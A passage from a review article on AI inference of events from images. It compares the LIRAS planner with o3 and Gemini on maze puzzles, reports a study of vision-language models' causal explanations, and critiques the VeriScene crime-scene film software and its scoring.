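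| Gems: keys open another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

LIRAS did much better than o3 on four of the nine measures and slightly worse on three. The puzzles with reusable keys show what the planner adds. In one maze, the agent heads for a distant blue key. If each key opens only one door, people favour gem B, because an agent that wanted another gem would have taken a nearer key. If a key opens every door of its colour, the distant key also opens the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way. The models that answered directly picked only gem B when keys were reusable. o3 had rated A and B about equally likely when each key opened only one door, so its answer changed in the opposite direction from people's.

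The last column shows that Gemini needed more than an explicit description of the world to give humanlike answers. But Ying and colleagues did not give the written program to o3, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger model would need the planner.

The researchers also had models describe the pictures in words for AutoToM, which works from text. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM's inferences became unreliable. LIRAS avoids this problem by reading a grid one cell at a time, which does not work for a photograph of a kitchen. The researchers also told LIRAS the grid size and listed the actions the agent could take.

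LIRAS needs a sequence of frames. To work from one frame, it could keep the program that describes the world and replace its last stage with something like backward tracing. The program already specifies what each action requires and changes, which would help identify the states that could have come before. The system would still need some idea of where the agent started, and a goal missing from Gemini's list would cause the same problem as the unseen noticeboard in the corridor. An advantage of this design is that someone could read the list and notice the missing goal.

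### Explanations that only sound right

When a model answers directly, its written explanation is often the main guide to its reasoning. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) tested whether such explanations reflect an understanding of cause and effect. Eight openly available models were shown photographs and asked, for example, what a strong wind would do to some beach umbrellas. In one version of the test the models simply answered, and in the other they first had to write a short causal chain, such as wind, then force on the umbrellas, then umbrellas falling over.

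The written answers scored between 6 and 8 out of 10 on average, but the chains scored below 2.5 for seven of the eight models. Training on 45,000 examples with chains did not close this gap for most models. One model had almost no gap before training, so at least some models of this kind can do the task.

Hoang and Hasan conclude that the other seven models write plausible text without grasping the causal structure. But many of the chains were blank or malformed, so some models may have had trouble with the format rather than the causes. The questions are also about what would happen rather than what did. Still, the results show a risk in relying on a model to explain a scene, because a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model could set out the steps behind it.

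Salimi and colleagues raise a related concern after testing language models up to GPT-5.4 on problems that include detective puzzles. They warn that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model is finding explanations, because it may be picking up on patterns in the test questions instead.

### Filming an alleged offence

A plausible but unsupported story could do the most harm in court. *VeriScene* (September 2026) tests its crime-scene software on 25 invented cases, including burglaries, fires and falls. Each case has four to seven photographs taken after the event and two or three witness statements. At least one statement in each case is partly unreliable, and photographs take precedence when they conflict with testimony. A hidden file records the true sequence of events and the physical fact that settles the case.

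In one fire, a V-shaped burn has its point at floor level, along a trail of spilled liquid. This shows that somebody poured fuel and lit it, rather than the haystack igniting by itself. The software's film shows the fuel, the ignition and the flames running along the trail. A simpler system, which gives all the evidence to a multimodal model in one prompt, depicted a generic fire outside the building.

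The table compares the two systems on the 20 cases held back for testing. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | *VeriScene* | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evidence files cited | 0.90 | 0 |
| True events in the written account | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Consecutive true events in the right order on film | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Physical plausibility of the film | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Visual quality of the film | 0.57 | 0.60 |

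The written account is probably better than the simpler system's. The improvement in the order of events could easily be due to chance, since there are only 20 cases and they vary widely. The films are no more physically plausible, even though the software renders a short trial clip and corrects the physical errors it finds. *VeriScene* attributes this to the limits of the video generator.

The first measure is less informative than it seems. The simpler system scores zero because it doesn't produce citations, and a citation shows only that the account mentions a photograph, not that the photograph supports the claim. When the researchers replaced the model that directs the work with a much weaker one and used a cheaper video generator, the software still cited 94% of the files, but only 12% of consecutive events appeared in the right order in the video.

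More seriously, the score for the written account does not penalize invented events. It counts how many true events the account includes, with a maximum of 0.5 if the account misses the decisive physical fact. An account that included every true event and added a struggle that never happened could get full marks, although the invented struggle might get someone convicted. A Gemini model wrote the drafts and a Gemini model marked them, which might also have raised the scores. A fairer test would have investigators check each claim against the evidence and count the unsupported ones.

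The software's repeated checks look for statements without a source. They allow up to two revisions, and the software used both in 19 of the 20 cases, so it was still finding faults after the first revision. If a contradiction remains, the software is supposed to report it instead of choosing one side without saying so.

Following forensic practice, the photographs in the invented cases show victims after their rescue, when they look unharmed. Early on, the model repeatedly mistook their appearance for evidence that no harm had occurred, until the researchers told it when such photographs are taken. An observer of the corridor likewise has to know how the moment captured by the camera was chosen.

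*VeriScene* presents the films as an aid to understanding the evidence, not a substitute for it. It says courts should see them, clearly labeled as AI-made, alongside the original photographs and statements. It also warns that a persuasive but mistaken film could bias a judge or jury. The label would not indicate which parts to doubt, because the video generator has to show every movement between one piece of evidence and the next, including those that nobody saw and that left no trace.
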